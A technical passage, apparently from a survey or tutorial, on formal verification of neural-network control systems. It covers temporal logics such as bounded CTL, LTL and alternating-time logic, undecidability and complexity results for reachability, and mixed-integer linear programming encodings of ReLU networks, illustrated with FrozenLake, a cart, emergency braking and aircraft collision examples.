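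*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires less of the generated images. It trains a replacement camera whose images need only lead the controller to the same actions as the real camera's images. Other differences between the images don't matter, but the replacement may no longer be suitable if the controller changes. It also produces only one image per state, so it leaves out changes in light or weather.

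Even with a good generator, the analysis can lose precision. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1 and the action is −x, so the next state, x + (−x), is always 0. If a verifier calculates the range of actions separately, as −1 to 0, and adds it to the range of states, it gets a range of −1 to 1 for the next state, because it ignores which action belongs to which state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak, reduces this error by combining the network and the environment's dynamics into one calculation. It also joins several time steps into a single larger network, so that errors accumulate more slowly.

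### An emergency braking study

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) writes the sensor as h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ stands for conditions such as light and weather. In the same state, different values of ξ can lead to different images and hence different actions, which makes the next state non-deterministic. Exact observation of the state is the special case h(s, ξ) = s.

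Akinwande and colleagues mainly test their method on a car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to choose how hard to brake. The researchers divide the starting states into 10,000 cells and analyse 11.9 seconds of driving. They first simulate many runs from each cell to look for failures, then try to prove the remaining cells safe. To do this, they calculate forward from the starting states and, where this is too imprecise, backward from the unsafe states.

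| Images | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the greyscale images, the new procedure decided every cell that the earlier method had left undecided. Nearly all of these cells were safe, so the earlier method had failed to decide them because its analysis was imprecise. Backward analysis proved 3,774 of them safe. On the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

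Most of the failures were unavoidable whatever the car perceived, so they do not indicate a fault in the networks. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car moving at speed v needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. By a rough calculation, in about 31.5% of the starting states the car is already too close to the obstacle to stop in time. The procedure found failures in 34.6% of the cells, and it counts a whole cell as unsafe if a single run from it fails.

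The complete greyscale result also depends on a poor model of the camera. Both verifiers used an image generator from the earlier work, whose images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to test frames from the driving simulator, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues trained a greyscale generator that scored 0.713 and a colour one that scored 0.823, but they used only the colour one for verification, and that analysis is incomplete. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to a real camera.

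Their own generators have latent variables with a physical meaning, such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The model lets these conditions change at every step, although real light rarely changes twenty times a second. As with the robot on the slope, this is conservative, because a violation in the model might occur only if the light flickers in a particular way.

A more accurate perception network can also be harder to verify. The colour results are for a convolutional network, which misjudged distances by 0.384 metres on average. Cai and colleagues' colour benchmark came with a larger network based on attention, a mechanism that relates different parts of an image to each other, with an average error of 0.166 metres. With 10 GPU-hours for each network, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention-based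 one.

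## The properties that can be stated

The reachable set of a system shows whether a forbidden state can ever occur. Many requirements also involve deadlines, the order of events, or the difference between what must and what may happen. Temporal logics express such requirements as formulas. The logic for NANES is a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), in which every formula covers a fixed number of future steps.

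### Bounded CTL

The simplest formulas are atoms, which are linear inequalities about one environment state. A number in parentheses stands for a component of the state, so (d1) + (d2) < 2 means components d1 and d2 sum to less than 2. The first component of the cart's state is its position, so (1) < 10 means the cart has not reached the far end of the track. In FrozenLake, (9) > 0.9 means the agent is on the goal tile, and "(3) < 0.1 and (7) < 0.1" means it is in neither hole.

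Larger formulas join smaller ones with "and" or "or", or put one of two temporal operators in front:

- AX^k φ means that φ holds after k steps on every path from the current state.
- EX^k φ means that φ holds after k steps on at least one path from the current state.

A temporal formula can contain another. For example, AX^2 EX^1 φ means that wherever the system is after two steps, a state in which φ holds can come next. Several useful operators are abbreviations for combinations of these two:

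| Operator | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AG^k φ | On every path, φ holds at each of the next k steps | AX^1 φ and … and AX^k φ |
| EF^k φ | On some path, φ holds at one of the next k steps | EX^1 φ or … or EX^k φ |
| AF^k φ | On every path, φ holds at one of the next k steps | AX^1 φ if k = 1; otherwise AX^1 (φ or AF^(k−1) φ) |
| EG^k φ | On some path, φ holds at each of the next k steps | EX^1 φ if k = 1; otherwise EX^1 (φ and EG^(k−1) φ) |
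| E(φ U^k ψ) | On some path, ψ holds within k steps, and φ holds until then | ψ or (φ and EX^1 ψ) if k = 1; otherwise ψ or (φ and EX^1 E(φ U^(k−1) ψ)) |

Replacing E with A in the last row gives "until" for every path.

AF^k needs its step-by-step definition because different paths may satisfy φ at different times. Suppose the FrozenLake agent is on tile 6, whose successors are 5, 6 and 9, and φ means that the agent is not on tile 5. If the agent moves to tile 5, its next move must take it to 2, 6 or 8, so on every path it is off tile 5 at least once in the next two steps, and AF^2 φ is true. But AX^1 φ is false because the agent may move to tile 5 first, and AX^2 φ is false because it may stay on tile 6 and then move to tile 5. EG^k has a similar problem, because the agent can be on tile 5 after one step and can be there after two, but it cannot be there both times on a single path.

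AG^k φ covers only steps 1 to k, so a requirement that includes the current state must be written "φ and AG^k φ". Even if AG^k φ is true, φ may fail after step k. For example, when the toy policy controls the cart from rest at position 0, AG^4 ((1) < 10) is true because the cart is at position 8 after four seconds, but AG^5 ((1) < 10) is false because the cart hits the end a second later.

A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every initial state, even when the formula begins with E. If the initial set is a region, EF^k φ requires every point in it to have a path that reaches φ within k steps. A single run on which φ fails within k steps refutes AG^k φ, but refuting EF^k φ requires an initial state from which no path reaches φ within k steps.

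### Why the inequalities are strict

Atoms can use < and > but not ≤, ≥ or =, because the checker negates the property and searches for an initial state in which the negation is true. Negating a formula swaps A with E and "and" with "or", and turns < into ≥. For example, the negation of AG^5 ((1) < 10) is EF^5 ((1) ≥ 10), so the solver looks for a run that reaches position 10 within five steps. If properties could contain ≤, their negations would contain >, which MILP solvers do not accept.

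Bounded CTL has no negation sign, but this limits it little because every operator has its opposite in the language. It cannot express negations that include a boundary value. For example, it can express "the position is not 9" as "(1) < 9 or (1) > 9", but not "the position is exactly 9". This makes no difference in FrozenLake, where every component is 0 or 1 and thresholds such as 0.1 and 0.9 separate the two.

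### What holds on the ice

Full CTL also has versions of these operators with no time limit, written without the k. No algorithm can check them for every NANES, but FrozenLake has so few states that the table of successors is enough to evaluate them. The results below are for the original example policy, starting from tile 1.

| Requirement | Formula | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never falls into a hole | AG (no hole) | true | Neither hole is reachable |
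| The agent may reach the goal within three steps | EF^3 goal | false | The shortest route takes four |
| The agent may reach the goal within four steps | EF^4 goal | true | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 |
| It may do so without using tile 2 or tile 6 | E((not on 2 or 6) U^4 goal) | true | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| The agent is certain to reach the goal | AF goal | false | It can bump into the edge at tile 1 for ever |
| The goal always remains reachable | AG EF goal | true | Every reachable tile has a path to tile 9 |
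| Once at the goal, the agent stays there | AG (not at goal, or AX^1 goal) | false | It can slip from tile 9 to tile 8 |

AF goal and AG EF goal are easy to confuse. A run that stays stuck on tile 1 forever violates AF goal, but AG EF goal still holds because every reachable tile, including tile 1, has a path to the goal of at most four steps.

### What "some path" means

EF^4 goal means that at least one path takes the agent to the goal within four steps. The policy leaves the agent no choices, so the paths differ only in how it slips, and the formula doesn't mean that the agent can choose to reach the goal.

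In the run 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, the agent reaches the goal only because it slips. On tile 1 it chooses down but slips sideways to tile 2. There it chooses left, back to the start, but slips down to tile 5. Only its last two moves go where it intended. Every route to the goal enters tile 5 from tile 2 or tile 4, and under this policy the agent makes that move only by slipping. Without slipping, it would move back and forth between tiles 1 and 4 and never reach the goal.

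In a NANES, E means that the environment might produce an outcome, and A means that the policy guarantees the outcome whatever the environment does. To show that the agent achieves something, an engineer needs a formula that begins with A. Formulas that begin with E can be used, for example, to check that a policy has not made a goal impossible.

### Linear temporal logic over real numbers

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe single paths, and a system satisfies a formula only if every path from every initial state does. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues use, atoms have the form c·x ≤ d, where x is the environment state, c is a list of coefficients and d is a number. The inequality is non-strict because the solver finds the largest possible value of c·x and the checker compares it with d, rather than searching for a violation directly.

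The main operators are "next" (○), "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). The language also has "release" (R), where ψ R φ means that φ holds up to and including the moment when ψ first holds, or for ever if ψ never does. Formulas can be negated, but a formula and its negation can both fail for the same system. In FrozenLake, "the agent eventually reaches the goal" fails because of the run that stays on tile 1, and "the agent never reaches the goal" fails because the run 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 reaches it.

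The experiments in the same paper supply examples of the main kinds of property:

- Safety: in Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the formula is □(θ ≤ ε and |x| ≤ 1), with θ the pole's angle and x the cart's position. The condition |x| ≤ 1 abbreviates "x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1". As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that leans too far the other way does not violate it. A limit on |θ| would cover both sides.
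- Reaching a target: in Pendulum, the formula is ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end and ε ranges from 0.15 down to 0.01. A pendulum that swings up once and falls straight back satisfies it.
- Liveness: in Simple Spread, where several agents have to cover several landmarks, □◇(near a landmark) means that the first agent keeps coming back to some landmark. "Near" means that the horizontal and vertical distances add up to at most 0.1.
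- Stability: ◇□(near a landmark) means that from some moment on, the first agent is always near a landmark.

Stability implies liveness, since an agent that stays near a landmark is near one again and again. Hosseini and colleagues check time-limited versions of both, but their paper prints the two formulas in the opposite order to the descriptions. They report that the formula printed as ◇□ (stability) holds and the one printed as □◇ (liveness) fails, which is impossible. The results make sense if the labels are swapped, so that the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay.

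LTL cannot express AG EF goal, the property that the goal always remains reachable. FrozenLake satisfies AG EF goal, so an LTL formula that expressed this property would have to be true on every path in FrozenLake, including the one that stays on tile 1 forever. The formula would then also be true in a second system where that is the only path, but AG EF goal is false there because the goal is unreachable.

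CTL also cannot express some properties, such as ◇□ dry, which says that from some point on the robot is always somewhere dry. Suppose a robot may wait at its dock, which is dry, for as long as it likes, then cross a wet floor once and stay in a dry room for ever. Every path satisfies ◇□ dry, because the robot either never leaves the dock or ends up in the room. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG dry, is false because a robot that waits for ever never reaches a state from which all paths stay dry. It could still set out across the floor.

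### What agents can bring about

Properties about what an agent can achieve require an agent that still has a choice of actions. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues model agents that use neural networks only for perception. Their model is a kind of interpreted system in which an agent's local state consists of a private state and a percept, the network's output. The agent's protocol is hand-written and may permit several actions. All agents and the environment act simultaneously, the private states and the environment change, and each network then computes a new percept.

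Their logic is a bounded fragment of alternating-time temporal logic. It has two operators for a group Γ of agents, which may include the environment:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X^k φ means that the group can bring about φ at step k, whatever the others do.
- ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ means that the group cannot prevent φ at step k.

Akintunde and colleagues point out that EX is the special case in which the group contains all the agents and the environment. "Some path" thus means that the agents and the environment can together bring about φ. When a policy permits only one action, as in a NANES, their definitions make ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X^1 φ the same as AX^1 φ, because that action has to lead to φ whatever the environment does.

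The test case is an encounter between two aircraft, each with its own VerticalCAS. The networks issue advisories, and each pilot chooses among the accelerations that the advisory permits. The aircraft start less than 100 feet apart in altitude, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. They are "safe" when they are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The property ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe means that one pilot can ensure the aircraft are safe at step k, and ⟦intruder⟧X^k safe means that the other pilot cannot prevent it.

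The first property implies the second, but not the reverse. Suppose safety requires one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Whatever the intruder does, the first pilot has a choice that keeps both aircraft safe, so the intruder cannot prevent safety. But the pilots act simultaneously, and neither climbing nor descending is safe against both of the intruder's options, so the first pilot cannot ensure safety alone.

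Akintunde and colleagues tested up to five steps, with two actions available to each pilot and a limit of one hour per check. At least one of their procedures finished every check up to three steps. At four and five steps, no procedure finished for two of the four starting altitudes.

The definition of ability lets an agent choose different permitted actions in two global states even if its local state is the same in both. Suppose the agent that cannot tell tile 2 from tile 4 is permitted to move in any direction. After it goes down from tile 1, it may be on either tile, and each has a different safe direction. Under this definition, the agent is able to avoid the holes on its next move, although it cannot tell which direction to take. A true result for ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ can therefore overstate what real agents could do, but a false result means that even better-informed agents would fail.

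### Properties for any number of agents

Some systems have no fixed number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends bounded CTL with variables that range over agents, so a formula can begin "for any two agents". The system satisfies a formula if the formula holds however many copies of the agent there are. Some properties need a minimum number of agents, so the method also looks for an emergence threshold, a number of agents at and above which the property always holds.

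Checking every group size separately would never end. In this model, an agent's next state can depend on which actions the others take, but not on how many agents take each one. A single abstract agent that records only which local states occur among the others can therefore represent all of them.

The example is a colony that needs a guard. An agent that guards loses 2 units of health. An agent that rests gains 1 unit if another agent is guarding, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. Agents start with 3 units, can have at most 4 and die at 0. A network with eight hidden neurons determines whether an agent volunteers, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

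Kouvaros and colleagues first checked whether, for any two agents, some path keeps both alive after k steps. Two agents are enough for k = 2, but k = 3, 4 and 5 require at least three. With two agents, the one that guards first drops to 1 unit while the other rises to 4. They then swap roles, which leaves both with 2. On the third step, any agent that guards dies, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents that take turns guarding have 1, 4 and 4 units after the first step, 2, 2 and 4 after the second, and 3, 3 and 2 after the third, so all survive.

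The corresponding property for every path fails after a single step, because all the volunteers may decide to rest. The environment does nothing in this game, so only the agents' choices cause branching. "Some path" here means that the colony survives if its members happen to coordinate, whereas in FrozenLake which path occurred depended on the ice. The interpretation of E therefore depends on what causes the branching. The logic has no operators for what a group can enforce, which Kouvaros and colleagues leave to future work.

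### Knowledge

Epistemic properties are claims about what agents know, as defined in interpreted systems. Neither of the logics for neural-symbolic agents has a knowledge operator, but both models contain the local states used to define knowledge.

An agent's knowledge in this sense depends on its policy as well as its sensors, because only reachable states count. In the earlier example, the agent cannot tell tile 2 from tile 4, and we can treat its observation as its local state. If its policy is to go left on tile 1 and it never reaches tile 2, it gets the ambiguous observation only on tile 4, so it knows where it is. If its policy is to go down on tile 1, it can reach both tiles and does not know which one it is on.

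Knowledge here means that the information is available to the agent, whether or not the network uses it. The agent that controls the cart therefore knows the cart's velocity, even though the toy policy does not use it.

### Reasons for an action

None of these logics can express why a network chose an action. If two policies choose the same actions in all reachable states, they produce the same transition system and satisfy the same temporal formulas. For example, a network that implements the example policy might go left on tile 2 because it computes this from the position of the hole, because it has learned to return to the start, or because it has memorised a direction for each tile.

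Formulas could also refer to numbers inside the network. Hosseini and colleagues note that atoms about an agent's hidden state would be easy to add. An engineer could then require that a hidden value always stays below 0.5, but could not tell from the logic what that value means. With BDI agents, by contrast, a formula can refer to beliefs and goals by name.

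## Which properties can be decided, and at what cost

In FrozenLake, a table of successors was enough to check properties without a time limit, but no algorithm can check such properties for every NANES. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a NANES ever reaches a certain kind of state. This holds even without uncertainty, since their proof uses a deterministic environment, a single initial state and a policy that always outputs the same action.

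### A NANES that runs a computer program

The proof turns an arbitrary computer program, represented as a Turing machine, into a NANES. Turing machines are a simple mathematical model of computation that can express any program. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into cells that each contain a symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next internal state. The machine repeats these steps until it enters a halting state, if it ever does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine halts.

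The tape can grow without limit, but an environment state has a fixed number of components. The construction therefore stores the tape in the decimal digits of two real numbers, one for each side of the head. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2, where 0 means a blank cell. An environment state consists of the number of the internal state, the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the right of the head. In both real numbers, the first digit after the decimal point represents the cell nearest the head.

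Suppose the tape contains 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and the head is on the third cell. The left part is then 0.12, the symbol under the head is 1, and the right part is 0.201. If the table specifies "write 2 and move right", the next environment state follows from simple arithmetic:

- The new 2 becomes the nearest cell on the left, so the left part becomes (2 + 0.12) × 0.1 = 0.212.
- Multiplying the right part by 10 gives 2.01. Its whole part, 2, is the new symbol under the head, and the remainder, 0.01, is the new right part.

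The tape now contains 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, with the head on the fourth cell. A left move works the same way, with the two parts swapped.

All of this is linear except taking the whole part and looking up the table, which both select from finitely many cases. The transition function is therefore piecewise-linear, as NANES requires. If the halting state has the highest number, N, the atom (1) > N − 1 is true exactly when the machine has halted. An algorithm that decided reachability for every NANES would also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

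Akintunde and colleagues state the theorem for formulas of the form AF α, but their construction uses EF. AF and EF are equivalent here because each state has exactly one successor, so there is only one path.

The policy and the environment can also swap roles, so that the policy computes the machine's next step and the environment takes the action as its next state. Reachability is therefore undecidable for neural policies even in a trivial environment.

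Checking whether the system can reach an unsafe state in one step, then two, then three will eventually find a violation if one exists, because any violation occurs after a finite number of steps. If the system is safe, this search never ends. Other methods can prove some systems safe for all time, but none can do so for every safe system.

### How a continuous network reads a digit

When the policy simulates the machine, a ReLU network has to compute the whole part of a number. The whole part jumps from 1 to 2 as the number reaches 2, but a ReLU network's output is continuous. Hosseini and colleagues therefore call this step of the proof incorrect.

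The network only has to be right for numbers that come from a tape. If it had to be right for every number between 0 and 3, their objection would be decisive. Let x be 10 times a tape number. Since every digit is 0, 1 or 2, x lies between 0 and 0.222…, 1 and 1.222…, or 2 and 2.222…. The network's output can rise gradually in the gaps between these ranges, because its values there don't matter.

Four ReLU neurons are enough. Two compute a = max(0, 3x − 4) and b = max(0, 3x − 1). The other two compute c = max(0, 1 − a) and d = max(0, 1 − b), and the network outputs 2 − c − d.

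| x | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 2.03 | 5.03 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The output is wrong for x = 1.5, but no tape produces that value. If the tape used all ten digits, there would be no gaps between the values for tapes with different first digits. For example, 1.999… and 2 are equal, but they would represent tapes that begin with 1 and 2 respectively. The lookup in the machine's table similarly works because internal states and symbols are whole numbers with gaps between them.

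Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, trace this technique to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991. Their version writes the tape in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Hosseini and colleagues also give another proof of undecidability, for policies with memory. It uses a recurrent network as the policy, an environment that copies its action, and earlier proofs that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the disputed step.

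### The role of unlimited precision

These proofs assume real numbers of unlimited precision. A tape with 1,000 symbols on one side of the head needs a number with 1,000 decimal digits. Each move of the head multiplies one of the two tape numbers by 10, which makes any error in that number ten times larger. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits, so the simulation would fail once the tape extended much beyond 16 cells on either side.

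If every number is stored in a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many states, so reachability is decidable in principle by the same search that checked the cleaning robot. But the cart's position and velocity, stored as two 64-bit numbers, have up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) combinations. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to check them all.

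Deciding whether one node can reach another is in PSpace even for a graph with exponentially many nodes, provided that the graph has a short description. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem with memory polynomial in the size of that description, although it may take exponential time. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) use this result in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* to analyse single networks. The result also applies to a closed loop over machine numbers, because the policy and the transition function are a short description of a very large graph.

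As with the rounded version of ACAS Xu, a proof about a system that rounds its numbers does not automatically hold for the exact system, or vice versa.

### One decision by one network

Verification is decidable even over the real numbers when the number of steps is fixed. In the simplest case, one ReLU network is applied once, and the problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others.

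This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

An input that produces the required output can serve as a certificate only if it is short enough to write down, and because inputs are real numbers, a suitable one might have too many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and others, which introduced the verifier Reluplex, overlooked this problem. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of whether each ReLU neuron outputs its own input unchanged or 0. Once these choices are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming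 can find a suitable input in polynomial time. The same argument shows that if there is a suitable input, there is one with only polynomially many digits.

The proof of hardness translates 3SAT problems into networks. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and solving it means choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause is true. The network receives one number per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. It then adds up the results for all clauses. The problem has a solution exactly when some assignment makes this sum equal the number of clauses.

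The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, since a value such as 0.4 has no meaning in the puzzle. The network can test each input x between 0 and 1 by computing 1/2 − max(0, 1/2 − x) − max(0, x − 1/2). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive for every value in between. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in how earlier proofs handled this requirement and repaired the version by Katz and others.

The problem remains NP-hard even for small or narrow networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) shows it for networks with one input and one output, and Bournez and colleagues show it for networks with four neurons per layer, provided the network can have many layers. The number of ReLU neurons matters more. With n of them, there are up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons to consider, but the problem can be solved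 in polynomial time if n has a fixed upper limit.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that this problem also remains NP-complete when the network uses fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic and the requirements are linear. For fixed-point numbers, it becomes PSpace-complete if the requirements can refer to individual bits and the bit width is given as part of the problem. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, so an input to the network can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the more expressive requirements, although an earlier hardness proof had suggested that rounding itself makes verification harder.

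### Safety over several steps

Bounded safety, written AG^k safe, is coNP-complete. The class coNP is like NP, but with short certificates for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Here the certificate is a counterexample of at most k steps. The problem is hard even for one step, because that step already involves a whole network.

Non-determinism doesn't put bounded safety in a harder complexity class. The number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the bound k, but one unsafe run is enough for a counterexample. Hosseini and colleagues prove that bounded LTL is also decidable for agents with memory in the form of hidden states, because the number of variables needed to describe a run grows only linearly with its length.

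In the coNP result, a limit of k steps counts as k symbols of input, since AX^k stands for k nested copies of AX^1. Writing k in binary makes the input much shorter. A limit of 1,000,000 takes only 20 digits. Bournez and colleagues analyse both ways of writing k for a ReLU network with four neurons per layer whose output becomes its next input. This is the same as a closed loop in which the environment adopts the action as its next state. They ask whether any starting point in a given region leads to a target region.

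| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| k, counted as k symbols | NP-complete |
| k, written in binary | NExpTime-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

NExpTime is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Since a safety property fails exactly when an unsafe state is reachable, safety for k steps becomes coNExpTime-complete when k is written in binary.

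For the two results with a time limit, Bournez and colleagues had to handle whole regions of starting points, as practical verification does. Almost no point in such a region encodes a tape. The simulation could misread a number in one of the gaps, like x = 1.5 above, and reach the target by accident. To prevent this, they use one of the network's four numbers as a warning flag. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The target region contains only points where the flag is 0, so the simulation cannot reach the target once it has read an invalid digit.

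### Alternating "all" and "some"

Full bounded CTL is harder because formulas can alternate between A and E. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking it is PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSpace. They prove this by translating quantified Boolean formulas, which put "for every" or "there is" in front of each true-or-false variable. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSpace-complete problem.

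For example, the formula "for every x1 there is an x2 such that (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)" is true, because x2 can always be the opposite of x1. The environment state has three components, one for each variable and one for the result. The variable components start at −1, which means "not yet set". At each step the network selects the first variable that has no value, and the environment sets it to 0 or 1. Once both have values, the network counts the true clauses and the environment stores the count.

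The property to check is AX^1 EX^1 AX^1 ((3) > 1.5). The first AX^1 stands for "for every x1", EX^1 stands for "there is an x2", and the last AX^1 gives the system a step to store the count. The property is true because x2 can always receive the opposite value to x1, which makes both clauses true. Swapping the quantifiers gives EX^1 AX^1 AX^1 ((3) > 1.5), which is false because x2 may receive the same value as x1. The formula in the original proof omits the storage step and tests for equality, which bounded CTL does not allow, but both mistakes are easy to fix.

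The upper bound is coNExpTime, in which a "no" answer can have an exponentially long certificate that takes exponential time to check. The MILP solver works on the negated property, where each EX becomes AX and needs a separate copy of the constraints for every successor. With b successors per state and k nested steps, there can be b^k copies, so the constraints can grow exponentially. Properties that use only A operators stay in coNP because their negations contain only E operators, which avoid this growth.

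These results leave a gap because every problem in PSpace is also in coNExpTime, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. The recent results by Bournez and colleagues and by Alsmann and colleagues concern reachability, so they do not establish the complexity of checking formulas that alternate A and E.

The upper and lower complexity bounds match if there is only one initial state. An algorithm can explore the tree of runs one branch at a time and keep only the current branch in memory. The numbers in each state gain only polynomially many digits over k steps, so polynomial memory is enough. The hardness proof also uses a single initial state, so this case is PSpace-complete.

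A similar argument seems to work for a region of initial states. There may be exponentially many constraints on the starting point, but each comes from a single run and has polynomial size. Standard results on linear inequalities then imply that if any starting point violates the property, one with polynomially many digits does too. An algorithm could try all such points one at a time, reusing the same memory. This sketch suggests that the true complexity is PSpace, though Akintunde and colleagues claim only the coNExpTime bound.

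### Other activation functions and gentler systems

The results above depend on networks being piecewise-linear. Many networks instead use smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, which involve exponentials. Whether exact verification of such networks is decidable depends on unproven mathematical hypotheses.

Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some allowed input leads to an output within δ of the target region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. This problem is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions, even with six neurons per layer. It is also NP-complete for k steps if k is written in unary, as k symbols. The binary case remains open because the proof would need too much numerical precision.

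All these classifications describe the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are unusual. They read a tape encoded in base 4 by multiplying a number by 4 at every move, so tiny differences between starting points grow rapidly. A controller that steers its system toward a target tends to shrink such differences. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability within a time limit is easier than NExpTime for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but they leave the question open.

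## Checking bounded properties by mixed-integer linear programming

A bounded property fails exactly when some initial state satisfies its negation. Akintunde and colleagues turn the search for such a state into a mixed-integer linear program. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Negate the property and push the negation inward until it reaches the atoms.
2. Add the condition that the starting point is an initial state.
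3. Translate the resulting formula into linear constraints.
4. Run a MILP solver. If it finds a solution, the property is false and the solution contains a counterexample. If no solution exists, the property is true.

In a simple example, the state is the water level x of a tank in metres, initially between 1 and 2. At each step the policy drains half of any water above 2 metres, lowering the level by 0.5·max(0, x − 2), which a single ReLU neuron can compute. Rain then adds either nothing or 1 metre, so b = 2. The property AX^2 ((1) < 3.4) requires the level to be below 3.4 metres after two steps. Its negation is EX^2 ((1) ≥ 3.4), so the solver searches for a starting level and two amounts of rain that bring the water to 3.4 metres or more.

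### One neuron as linear constraints

The only part of a ReLU network that is not linear is the function max(0, z). Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between −2 and 3, and let y be its output. The encoding adds a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ 3δ
- y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative inputs. If δ is 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z rules out positive inputs. The last constraint is then y ≤ z + 2, which has no effect because z is never below −2.

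| Input z | With δ = 1 | With δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | y = 1.5 | impossible, since y ≥ 1.5 and y ≤ 0 |
| −1 | impossible, since y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1 | y = 0 |
| 0 | y = 0 | y = 0 |

For general bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, the last two constraints are y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ). This way of switching constraints on and off with large enough constants is called the big-M method.

The bounds have to be correct. If z could reach 4, the constraints would require both y ≥ 4 and y ≤ 3, which would exclude the states that produce this input. The solver could then miss a violation that starts from one of those states.

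Some neurons need no binary variable. If the lower bound l on a neuron's input is at least 0, the neuron always outputs its input, and if the upper bound u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call these neurons stably active and stably inactive. A large fraction of the neurons in the networks they verified were stable, which helps explain how they could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

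### One step of the closed loop

The set of constraints C_i(x, y) holds exactly when y is the i-th successor of x, that is, when y = t_i(x, prot(x)). It contains the constraints for every neuron with x as the network's input, the linear equations that give the action, and the constraints for the transition function t_i.

In the cart example, a gust may reduce the cart's new velocity by 0.5. The inputs of the toy policy's two neurons are p − 7 and p − 8. The position p is between 0 and 10, so the first input is between −7 and 3 and the second is between −8 and 2. C_1 adds the cart's equations of motion, and C_2 adds the same equations with the gust. At position 2 and velocity 2, the only solution of C_1 is (4.5, 3) and the only solution of C_2 is (4.5, 2.5), which are the two successors calculated earlier.

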